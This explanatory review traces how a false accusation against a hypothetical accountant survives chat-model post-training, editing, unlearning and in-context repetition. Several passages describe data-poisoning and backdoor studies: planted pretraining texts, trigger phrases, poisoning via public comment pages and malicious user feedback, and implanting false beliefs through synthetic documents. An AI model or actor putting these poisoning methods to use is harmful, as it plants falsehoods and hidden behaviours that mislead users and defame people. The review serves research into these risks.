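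Training stops at 0.617 in this example because of the penalty. The starting policy has an average reward of 0.70 and no penalty. The solution has a reward of 0.864 and a penalty of 0.074, for a total of 0.79. A policy that always accused Ellison would get the full reward of 1 but have a penalty of 0.69, for a total of 0.31, which is lower than the starting policy's 0.70.

The scores in the other case require many informed raters. Suppose that a share $s$ of raters have seen the record and always pick the denial over the accusation, while the rest choose between the two at random. The denial then wins $(1+s)/2$ of the comparisons. For a score difference of 2 it has to win 88%, so about three-quarters of the raters must know the facts. A smaller share is enough to make the denial as likely as the accusation, 43% at β = 1 and only 11% at β = 4. But stronger optimisation also amplifies raters'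 mistakes. If nobody knows the facts and 55% of raters find the accusation more convincing, training at β = 4 makes the accusation 5.6 times as likely as the denial.

A high reward also barely raises the probability of a true answer that the model rarely gives. The verifiable-reward paper *SAGE* (2026) notes that the formula raises rare answers only in proportion to their initial probability. If the denial started at a probability of 0.001 and the accusation at 0.699, the informed raters' scores would raise the denial to only 0.005. The accusation would fall to 0.46, and most of the lost probability would go to "I don't know".

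Reinforcement learning of this kind reweights answers that the model already produces, and it corrects a falsehood only if the reward scores it lower than a true answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) similarly concludes, for agreement with users, that optimisation can amplify a bias but does not create one, so the source must lie in the reward. The paper also shows that the change in the probability of any yes-or-no feature of the answers is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the starting probability. If a model is already almost certain of an answer, rightly or wrongly, that answer's probability therefore changes little unless the reward difference or β is large.

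In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers to each school mathematics problem from versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters. With or without post-training, the models gave at least one correct answer to between 94% and 97% of the problems. But a single attempt succeeded 56% of the time for the base model and 93% of the time for Olmo 3 Think, which reasons before it answers. Much of this improvement probably came from supervised fine-tuning, since versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning succeeded on only 49% to 61% of single attempts.

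The formula treats each prompt separately, so it applies directly to the question about Ellison only if the developers trained on that question, which they almost certainly did not. Training changes the model's answers about her only through what it generalises from other prompts, such as a habit of giving definite answers about people. Lambert observes that reinforcement learning can change specific behaviours with little effect on others. By his account, the developers of Tülu 3 used only mathematics prompts in that stage, and the model kept its other abilities. Training on unrelated prompts could therefore leave the probability of the accusation roughly unchanged.

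### How the main algorithms differ

Nobody can list every possible answer and multiply its probability by $e^{\beta r}$, because the number of possible answers is astronomical. Developers use approximations.

Proximal policy optimisation (**PPO**) is the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT. The current policy generates answers, and the reward model scores them. A second network, the critic, estimates the reward to expect at each point in the answer. The update raises the probability of an answer's tokens if the reward is higher than expected and lowers it if the reward is lower. PPO also limits the size of each step. Once a token has become, for example, 20% more likely than it was when the model generated it, raising its probability further does not improve the objective. Shapira and colleagues note that PPO approximates the exact solution when it runs close to convergence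 on a sufficiently flexible model.

**GRPO**, or group relative policy optimisation, doesn't use a critic. The model generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group of ten answers about Ellison contains five accusations, two denials and three abstentions. If a verifiable reward gives 1 to the correct answer, the denial, and 0 to anything else, each denial has an advantage of +2 and each of the other eight answers has −0.5. This reward therefore discourages "I don't know" as much as the accusation. If none of the ten answers is a denial, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens about 11% of the time when the denial has a probability of 0.2, and about 99% of the time when it has a probability of 0.001.

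GRPO works with any reward, including a reward model's score, although it is often associated with verifiable rewards. When it uses a reward model's score, it can strengthen a falsehood as easily as PPO can. If definite answers score 1 and abstentions score 0, each of the five accusations in the same group gets an advantage of +0.65, and each abstention gets −1.53.

**DPO**, which has no separate reward model, also needs no fresh answers during training. It relies on rearranging the exact solution, so that the reward becomes $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$ plus a constant. When this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, the constant cancels, and the loss for each comparison is

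$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_0(y_c)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_0(y_r)}\right]\right).$$

The model trains directly on this loss, using a fixed set of chosen and rejected answers. If every comparison about Ellison pairs a definite answer with an abstention, the data contains no preference between the accusation and the denial. Adding a comparison between those two would help, but perhaps less than expected. The loss depends on how the chosen answer's probability changes relative to the rejected one's, so both answers can become less likely while other text becomes more likely. Karouzos and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues (2025) on such shifts to unintended outputs.

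**Best-of-N selection** generates N answers, scores them and shows the user the highest-scoring one, without changing the model's weights. Shapira and colleagues show that, if no two answers tie, selection multiplies each answer's starting probability by exactly $N U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the chance that a random answer scores no higher than that one. With four attempts at the Ellison question and ties broken at random, the system would show an accusation 71% of the time if the scores came from raters who cannot check the record, and only 6% of the time if they came from raters who know it. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the winning answers, a method that Lambert calls rejection sampling.

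### What developers report using

Descriptions published in 2025 and 2026 show no single recipe:

| Model | Reported training with rewards or preferences |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | DPO on about 1 million comparisons, then verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts |
| DeepSeek R1 | Verifiable rewards, rejection sampling, then a mix of verifiable rewards and preference reward models |
| Olmo 3 | DPO, then a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no penalty for leaving the starting policy |
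| Rufus-Air | GRPO with the scores of an openly available reward model |
| Beam | GRPO, with a language model's verdicts as the main reward for chat |

*Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an open post-training recipe whose developers chose GRPO over DPO so that the reward would act on the model's own answers rather than on a fixed collection. They collected no new human judgments and used only the prompts from a public set of comparisons. Beam's reward comes from a judge model that compares each new answer with a reference answer. Its developers found that these verdicts worked better than numerical scores from the judge, which covered only about a quarter of the available range within a group of answers. Both teams subtracted a penalty for length; Beam's did so because its reward model favoured longer responses.

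The developers of several large models now add another step. They train specialist versions with reinforcement learning, then train one final model to match the specialists' token probabilities on text that the final model generates. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Developers have not published full details of the most complex models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

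For a question about a private person, the source of the reward seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm. Such questions seldom have verifiable rewards. A learned reward model or a judge model can score any answer, but it may have no information about the person beyond its own training text. The exact formula describes some chat models better than others. Olmo 3's final stage has no penalty, so the policy that maximises its reward can give zero probability to every answer except the highest-scoring ones.

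### Raters' preference for familiar text

So far, raters who could not check Ellison's record have treated the accusation and the denial alike. They may not do so in practice. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people systematically prefer text that is typical, meaning text to which a base model gives a high probability. They call this typicality bias and explain it partly through mere exposure and fluency. In their model, the reward is

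$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ stands for the real usefulness of the answer and α for the strength of the bias (a noise term is left out here).

To measure α, they used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the average log-probability per token under a base model predicted which answer raters found more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in log-probability went from one standard deviation below average to one above. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted statistically for correctness, α was slightly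 lower, between 0.46 and 0.49.

The researchers examined four other collections. Most lacked separate correctness ratings, so the researchers counted how often the preferred answer was the more probable one. Across five base models, this happened 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This is weaker evidence of a human bias, because better answers may also be more probable. In one collection, UltraFeedback, the preferences came from GPT-4 rather than people.

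Putting the biased reward into the exact solution gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha\beta}\,e^{\beta r_{\text{true}}(y)}.$$

An exponent above 1 sharpens the distribution by making the most common answers more probable and the rest less so. If raters found the three answers about Ellison equally useful, α = 0.57 and β = 1 would raise the accusation's probability from 0.5 to 0.59, while the denial would fall from 0.2 to 0.14 and the third answer from 0.3 to 0.27. The accusation would then be 4.2 times as likely as the denial, up from 2.5. Repetition of the claim would therefore raise the accusation's probability twice, first in the base model's training and again when raters favoured answers that were already probable under the base model. This bias would also weaken the effect of a good reward. With scores from raters who know the record, the denial would reach 0.44, compared with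 0.53 without the bias.

These figures probably overstate the effect. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but their formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If the answers are 20 tokens long, the same α gives an exponent of about 1.03, which would make the accusation only 2.6 times as likely as the denial.

The HelpSteer analysis does not show whether the bias favors familiar claims or clear grammar and conventional phrasing, since all of these can raise an answer's log-probability. A rater who has never heard of Ellison has no reason to find the accusation familiar, however often it appeared in the base model's training data. The bias should be more of a problem for popular misconceptions, which raters have heard many times and which are also common in training data. "Equal correctness" in HelpSteer means that the raters gave equal marks,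 so a false answer they believed would have counted as correct.

### Other explanations for narrow answers

Zhang and colleagues proposed typicality bias to explain mode collapse, the tendency of chat models to give nearly the same answer every time. When they asked for a US state, the answer was California 95% of the time, although New York was more common in the sample of training text they used for comparison. The most common name in the text is therefore not always the most common answer. They got a spread much closer to that of the training text by asking for several answers with a probability for each, the technique that gives their paper its title.

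GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) dispute that raters are the main cause. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, they show that the objective can cause collapse even when the preferences are unbiased. With a penalty weight as low as 0.001 (β = 1,000 in the notation used here), a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the ratio between two answers' probabilities by about 22,000. Answers with exactly equal rewards keep their starting ratio at any β. The two explanations therefore predict different results for tied answers. The accusation would stay 2.5 times as likely as the denial if the objective alone is responsible, but that ratio would grow if raters favour typical text. Both explanations could be right, because a weak penalty would magnify even a slight preference for familiar wording.

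As a remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good answers that started out rare, so that all good answers become equally likely. If the reward did not distinguish the accusation from the denial, this would give both the same probability. That would remove the advantage the accusation gained from repetition, but half of the definite answers would still be false.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to maximising average reward, which the penalty only opposes. This could happen because a common answer comes up more often, so training in small steps has more chances to reinforce it. If so, the ratio between the accusation and the denial might not stay at 2.5 to 1, even if both earned the same reward.

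The stage at which variety disappears is also evidence against a single cause. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The changes are in percentage points of the base model's variety:

| Version of Olmo 3 | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (ordinary chat) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
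| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came before any preference training. The researchers link it to the fine-tuning data, since the Think version learned from the answers of just two other models. Zhang and colleagues found a similar early drop in Tülu 3, where variety in poems fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. Raters' preferences might explain the drop after DPO, but not the earlier one.

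Narrowing is not inevitable either. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) found that some models' solutions to programming problems were more varied than people's, while other models' were less varied. Further fine-tuning on human solutions brought both groups of models closer to the human level.

The repeated material can also come from post-training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A false claim in such a collection could have a disproportionately large effect because post-training uses far less text than pre-training.

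Whatever its cause, narrowing can expose more people to a false claim and make the claim harder to detect. A model that accuses Ellison in half of its answers will often contradict itself when people ask twice, which might make them suspicious, but once it has narrowed to the accusation, it gives nearly everyone the same answer. Changing the sampling settings may not bring the other answers back. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among options gave the same one in over 94% of calls, in some cases with a probability more than a million times that of the alternatives. Getting the same answer ten times from such a model is therefore little evidence that the answer is true.

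## What later training removes and what it leaves in place

The base model learned the accusation against Mara Ellison, but most people use only the chat model that developers make from it. The reweighting formula predicts that the accusation will remain more probable than the denial unless the two receive different rewards. However, the formula describes an idealised policy, so the prediction needs checking on models that researchers have trained from scratch on text containing a known falsehood.

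### Tests that follow a claim into the chat model

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had planted. They then trained the models further on ordinary data, using supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

The researchers planted one set of texts to change the factual claims in the models' answers. They wrote 50 factual comparisons, all with the wrong answer (such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest), and 50 product comparisons, such as HP printers against Epson printers, with the winner picked at random. They generated 50 questions for each comparison, put 40 into the training text as short conversations in which an assistant gave the planted answer, and kept the other 10 for testing. The attack succeeded if the finished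 model gave the planted answer a higher probability than its opposite, which for the factual comparisons means a negative ΔLL.

After both stages of post-training, the models still favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, for both facts and products. The chart showing this increase has a scale that ends at 25 percentage points, so the planted text changed the preferred answer, on balance, in no more than about a quarter of the comparisons.

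That is a modest effect for a very large amount of text. A share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, or at least a million for each comparison if the researchers divided them evenly, so each short conversation probably recurred hundreds of times. The same share of Olmo 3's pre-training text would be 5.9 billion tokens, far more than anyone will write about an accountant. The paper also reports that a different attack, in which a trigger phrase makes the model produce gibberish, persisted at 0.001%, but the researchers did not test beliefs at any share below 0.1%.

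In another attack, the researchers tried to plant a trigger that would make the finished model comply with harmful requests. The finished models were no less safe than clean ones, and the researchers concluded in their 2024 paper that safety training had overwritten the effect. They later withdrew this explanation because the models had not reliably produced coherent harmful answers even before safety training. The study therefore contains no clear example of post-training erasing something learned in pre-training.

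People can plant text in a model's training data without access to the developer's computers. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that posting on public discussion pages is a feasible way to do this. A rumour that people repeat in comment sections could enter the data the same way, without anyone planning it.

Results from DPO answer only part of the question about reinforcement learning, because PPO and GRPO score the model's own new answers and could in principle penalise an accusation that is missing from DPO's stored comparisons. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that an action planted with a trigger appeared at least once in 32 attempts for 92.0% of test prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. That study tested a habit of action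 rather than a belief about a person, and a limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no test that follows a false factual belief through PPO or GRPO.

Pre-training text also appears to have lasting effects broader than a single fact. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models whose pre-training text included positive material about AI systems remained better aligned than the baseline after identical post-training. That post-training included 2.15 million conversations for fine-tuning and 270,000 preference pairs for DPO, so even substantial later training did not cancel the effect of the earlier text.

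### Why post-training may never touch the claim

Post-training data rarely mentions any particular private person. Even a collection of two million conversations is unlikely to include one about Ellison. Checking every fact in the pre-training text with verifiable rewards would be impractical. *PretrainRL* (2026) describes a DPO-based method for reducing factual errors during pre-training. It uses DPO partly because there is too much knowledge at that stage for verifiable rewards to be efficient.

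The penalty for leaving the starting policy also indirectly helps to preserve the claim. Developers compute this penalty only on the training prompts, so it does not apply to a question about Ellison that isn't among them. But staying close to the starting policy on the training prompts usually means smaller changes to the model's weights, which makes its answers on other subjects less likely to change.

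Even if the prompts included a question about Ellison, a reward that scored the accusation and the denial equally would not change the ratio between them. Post-training could still make both answers rarer. Suppose the model learns to decline questions about private people in general, and the share of questions about her that it declines rises from 30% to 90%. If the other answers shrink in proportion, 7% of its responses make the accusation and 3% deny it. Someone who asks two or three times will probably see the model decline every time. But if a differently worded question gets an answer, the accusation is still more likely than the denial.

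Facts from pre-training seem to withstand later training fairly well. In *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025), after fine-tuning on each of four other tasks, models kept around 80% of the pre-training facts they had known beforehand. But an accusation that a model has barely learned could fade sooner, just as the *Hubble* models forgot biographies that appeared only early in training.

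### How firmly a model holds an implanted claim

A surviving claim would do less harm if a user could easily argue the model out of it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this by implanting false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta. They compared persuasive instructions in the prompt, direct edits to the weights, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. A language model wrote the synthetic documents in forms such as news articles and textbooks, set in a world where the false fact was true. The 24 facts ranged from the plausible, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, to the absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

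Fine-tuning on documents had the deepest effect. The models applied the false facts in related tasks and in estimates several logical steps removed from them. When the researchers told a model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles, its belief weakened only slightly. In debates with a second model that pointed out contradictions, it often argued back. Models usually abandoned facts that came only from the prompt when challenged in the same ways, and the direct edits seldom produced a coherent belief. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference to how often it gave the false answers.

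Plausible claims were the hardest to dislodge, while claims that contradicted basic science were easier to dislodge under scrutiny. The researchers also trained a classifier on a smaller model's internal activity to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. It detected most of the falsehoods but missed every false event dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before. An accusation of fraud against an unknown accountant resembles these events much more than it resembles a false law of physics.

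*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports a related pattern in a model trained with reinforcement learning. The stronger the internal sign that a claim in the prompt was false, the less often the model maintained the claim after two rebuttals. If this extends to claims learned in training, a rumour about Ellison could be hard to correct through rebuttals, because the model would have learned little that conflicts with it.

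Slocum and colleagues implanted the facts after the model had become a chat model, so they did not test whether such beliefs survive post-training. They also used 40,000 documents per fact, far more than a local rumour would produce, although in Ellison's case there is no well-known truth to overcome.

### Training on the correct facts

The most direct remedy is to train the model on the truth. If the model only matched frequencies, three more denials would balance the five accusations against Ellison and bring ΔLL to zero. Developers might hope that, without this extra training, the model will forget the accusations if later training leaves them out.

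In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and then compared two kinds of further training. In a study with a Qwen model, false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 prompts after 2,048 updates on text that excluded the affected countries. In another study, after the same number of updates on the true capitals, the models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons.

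The researchers also checked whether the models could use the repaired facts. In a game they devised, the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether a country's capital is in a group of four cities. A fixed rule then uses the answers to pick the capital from a list of eight. With the corrected models' answers, the rule picked the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. The figure was 88.4% for models that had trained only on true capitals and then received the same correction.

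The models' answers to the game's questions had become almost uninformative. The models favoured "true" for 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and for 49.0% of the rest. The rule picked the false capital on just 25 of 825 boards, so the old false claim had not returned.

This result comes from three runs with 11 capitals each, and it depended on how the false statements entered the training text. When the researchers added false statements beside the true ones instead of replacing the true ones, the corrected models scored 82.7% in the game. Ellison's case is more like this milder one, because the training text contains denials as well as accusations. Even so, a developer who corrects a claim should test the model on more than the direct question. A model might correctly answer that Ellison has no conviction and still judge poorly when a user asks it to compare several accountants.

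A model can also answer correctly while being close to giving the false answer. Tian and Rizoiu examined capitals that their smallest model still got right after training on false statements. The true answer's average log-probability per token exceeded the false one's by 18.4 in the clean model, but by only 0.15 in the model trained on falsehoods. A test that records only right and wrong answers would have missed nearly all of this change.

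A model can retain a story but lose its exact details. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model on real Facebook posts that reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police said that 183 people had faced legal action, but only 24 of them were charged over allegedly deliberate fires. Models trained on the posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected versions. Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183.

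In another experiment, the researchers changed the number and the wording separately. The phrase "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 58.3% of answers, even when the training text gave the correct number, 24. When the text gave the wrong number but described the charges accurately, none of the answers claimed arrests. Someone who searches a model's answers for the exact crime or date in the rumour about Ellison could therefore miss a vaguer accusation that damages her reputation just as much.

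Correction may also have side effects. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on claims that contradict its existing knowledge can cause misalignment, meaning conduct that its developers did not intend. This happened even with realistic material: false outcomes for 12 recent events where the model strongly preferred the true outcome. Correcting a falsehood that a model has learned well also contradicts its existing knowledge, so it might carry a similar risk. But in the training that caused the misalignment, the model was told to give false answers, so the result is only weak evidence against correcting a rumour with the truth.

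### Editing and unlearning

Knowledge editing changes selected weights to alter a model's answer about a particular fact. It takes much less computation than retraining, but the new answer may not last. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited several models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated tasks, testing 254 configurations. In one case, they made 1,000 edits to Llama 2 with the AlphaEdit method, and 93.23% succeeded at first. The success rate fell to 50.45% after they fine-tuned a small set of added weights, and to 24.36% when they fine-tuned all the weights instead.

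The results varied widely with the model and the method. When the researchers used a method called MEMIT to make 1,000 edits to GPT-J, an older model, fine-tuning all the weights barely changed the success rate (99.10% before and 98.74% after). A failed edit does not prove that the old answer has returned, because the model may give a third answer. But *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* also found that edited facts survived less well than facts from pre-training. If a developer edits out the accusation against Ellison and later adapts the model for another product, the correction could fail, so someone would have to check her case again.

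Unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain text. One method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability of that text. If unlearning perfectly removed the effect of the five accusations against Ellison, two denials and three reports of nothing on record would remain. A model that matched them would deny the conviction 40% of the time and report nothing on record 60% of the time, so it still would not be certain that Ellison has no conviction. Both are acceptable answers that do not repeat the accusation.

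Facts that a model has unlearned can return when developers train it on something else. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a Llama 2 chat model trained on facts about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of those authors, until it no longer gave their names. They then fine-tuned it on harmless questions and answers. When the unlearning had consisted of 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on other facts about the same ten authors did not bring the names back, but training on the names of different authors did after only a few updates, because these questions had the same form as the unlearned ones.

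A model might recover the accusation against Ellison in the same way, while learning to answer questions about people who do have convictions. None of the new training text would need to mention her, so a developer could easily overlook the risk. Yoon and colleagues suppressed this effect by rewording the unwanted questions in many ways before the unlearning. For Ellison, this would mean removing the answer to many versions of the question about her record.

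Unlearning offers even less protection if the model is trained on the same claim again. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes small edits that stopped a model from producing a secret it had memorised. Training on the secret brought it back after one to three steps, compared with two steps for the unedited model. A classifier reading the edited model's internal activity could also still detect the secret. This is stronger evidence that the secret was still there than the speed of relearning, because a model can sometimes learn new text quickly too. If the false articles about Ellison are still online when a developer collects text for the next update, the model may quickly relearn what the developer tried to remove.

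### False claims that enter through user feedback

Later training can also add a false claim that the base model did not have. Some developers train on users' positive and negative ratings of answers, which lets a user influence the model's weights. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated users who rated false answers positively. Their main tests used Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and KTO, a training method that learns from ratings of individual answers rather than comparisons between answers.

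In one experiment, 10% of 2,000 training examples promoted false claims about invented things, such as a made-up animal. The model chose the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before this training and in 51% to 65% afterwards, depending on how the simulated users had worded their requests. Its score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

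On open questions about the invented things, by contrast, the model answered in its own words and went back to what pre-training had taught, even after up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40% of them false. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them false, the claim appeared in 16% of open answers. The model seems to have learned to pick the false statement from a list well before it would include it in an open answer. A question that already contains the accusation would therefore be the more sensitive test in Ellison's case.

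The researchers describe the effect of DPO as comparable, but their figures are much lower, at about 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. KTO and DPO both learn from stored answers, so neither result shows what would happen under PPO with a reward model trained on the same ratings.

Ordinary feedback did not reliably cancel the effect of the false ratings. In a multiple-choice test with false financial news, training on 100 false examples among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false version from 34% to 73%. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the false examples all push the model in one direction, while most other feedback concerns unrelated subjects and does not counteract them. By the same reasoning, feedback about recipes or programming would do little to protect Ellison.

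Such ratings can also arise without any attacker. If a model sometimes accuses Ellison, users who have read the rumour may rate that answer as helpful in good faith. However, this risk is probably greater for people in the news than for a private accountant, because the effect took at least a hundred examples and few users would ask about her.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that GRPO with a rule-based reward is protected from false ratings because it does not use outside preference data. This protects only that stage, so a developer who also trains the model on user ratings, before or afterwards, would still need to check those ratings for false claims.

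## How a claim repeated in a conversation affects the next answer

If a user types the accusation against Mara Ellison five times, the model's next answer can change even though its weights stay the same. This is partly because the model copies from the conversation. Repetition can also make a model rate a claim as truer, although this effect varies greatly between models.

### Copying from earlier in the context

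Nearly all chat models are transformers, networks that move information between positions in a text through components called attention heads. At each token, a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and passes on information mainly from those with the largest weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a type called induction heads. If B followed A earlier in the context and A comes up again, an induction head makes B more likely.

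This takes two heads in different layers. Suppose the context contains "Ellison committed fraud" and the name "Ellison" later appears again, with each word as one token. The first head has already copied into each position the identity of the preceding token, so the position of "committed" records that "Ellison" came before it. At the second "Ellison", the induction head attends to that position and raises the probability of "committed" as the next token. If "committed" comes next, the same process raises the probability of "fraud". This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in the training text.

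In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most learning from context. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational, because the heads formed early in training, just when the models abruptly became better at using context. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports later experiments that switched these heads off in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The two smaller models then predicted artificial sequences no better than chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

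Copying also depends on components other than induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports induction heads in all eight small open models it examined, but switching off another component in the same layer, which processes each position separately, harmed copying at least as much as switching off the strongest induction head. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models. Olsson and colleagues also suspect that some induction heads match similar tokens, such as the same word in two languages, as well as identical ones. If so, reworded accusations could reinforce one another too.

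A language model becomes more likely to copy a sentence each time the sentence is repeated in its context. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated "Answer is A" in the context of LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, and the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They then tested 1,000 sentences from each of three collections on models with 125 million to 65 billion parameters. After ten repetitions, every model assigned a much higher probability to the sentences, even those made of random tokens.

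The sentences need not match exactly. When Yan and colleagues kept two tokens of a sentence and replaced the rest at random in each repetition, the probability of the second token rose from about 0 to 0.4 if the two were adjacent, and to 0.2 if other tokens separated them. Five different sentences that mention Ellison and fraud could therefore strengthen the link between the two words. A denial could do the same, since "Ellison did not commit fraud" contains both.

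Yan and colleagues trace this habit to the training text. In English Wikipedia, the more often a word has already appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again, so a model that predicts such text well has to learn the pattern. But the pattern can also distort answers. In one test, the researchers put five solved multiple-choice questions before each new one. When all five solutions were D, rather than spread evenly over the four letters, the model's accuracy rose from 59.5% to 77.2% on questions whose answer was D but fell from 64.4% to 58.1% on the others. The researchers had rearranged the options so that the solved examples were correct in both cases.

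Copying is a less complete explanation of how the model answers a direct question about Ellison's record, because the answer will probably start with "Yes" or "No", and neither word appears in the repeated accusation. Copying better explains what the model writes once it has started to describe her.

### When repetition counts against a value

A transformer can also learn to do the opposite. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained models with 26 million parameters from scratch on an artificial language. Each document contained 45 to 55 statements that assigned a value to an attribute of an entity, much as a sentence might name Ellison's employer. For one attribute, the document gave an old value 3, 5, 8, 12 or 16 times, then replaced it with a new value in a single later statement. The document ended with a question about that attribute, and the right answer was always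 the new value.

In this language, "choose the latest value" and "choose the rarest value" always give the same answer. To tell the two rules apart, Liao and Liang edited test documents, replacing all but one copy of the old value with the new value. The new value was still correct, but it was now also more frequent. If the models treated repetition as evidence, the edit should have strengthened their preference for the new value.

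When the training documents had repeated the old value at least five times, the edit weakened the preference for the correct value in 77% to 96% of test documents, depending on the number of repetitions. With three repetitions, it did so in 48% of test documents, so there was no clear tendency either way.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. In one configuration, the figure was 10%, 48% and 98% in three training runs that differed only in their random seed. All 75 models answered at least 99.9% of ordinary test questions correctly, so an accuracy test would not show whether a model treats repetition as evidence for or against a value. Liao and Liang conclude that the training text determined when the models learned to look up values, but not which of these two rules they learned.

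The experiment shows that repetition has no fixed effect on a transformer, since the effect depends on what repetition signalled in training. It does not show that a chat model would discount a rumour, because the models were tiny, had no post-training and learned from text in which the repeated value was always out of date. Suppose a user states the accusation five times and then writes once that the court archive has cleared Ellison. A model might handle that conversation well because it resembles the artificial documents. If the conversation contains only the five accusations, the model has no later value to choose.

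### Truth ratings after repetition

Researchers have adapted the illusory truth experiments from psychology to test whether repetition affects a model's judgment of truth. In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) tested 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated by text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model since withdrawn. Each participant rated 32 statements on truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful the statement was), then rated a second set of 32, half of which were repeated from the first. The model had no memory between prompts, so the researchers included its first set of ratings in the second prompt.

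Earlier exposure raised the truth rating of a statement at the midpoint of the 1-to-6 scale by 0.26 points for people and 0.54 for the model. It had no significant effect on the other three ratings. The effect disappeared when people or the model had rated the statement's truth at first exposure. This agrees with the much smaller effect that Ye and colleagues found among people who had to judge truth at first exposure.

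Newer models do not all behave this way. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested four small chat models on the 100 statements from the earlier study. They told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five news feeds in turn, each with four posts. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. The model could comment on, share or ignore each post. In the same conversation, it then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7.

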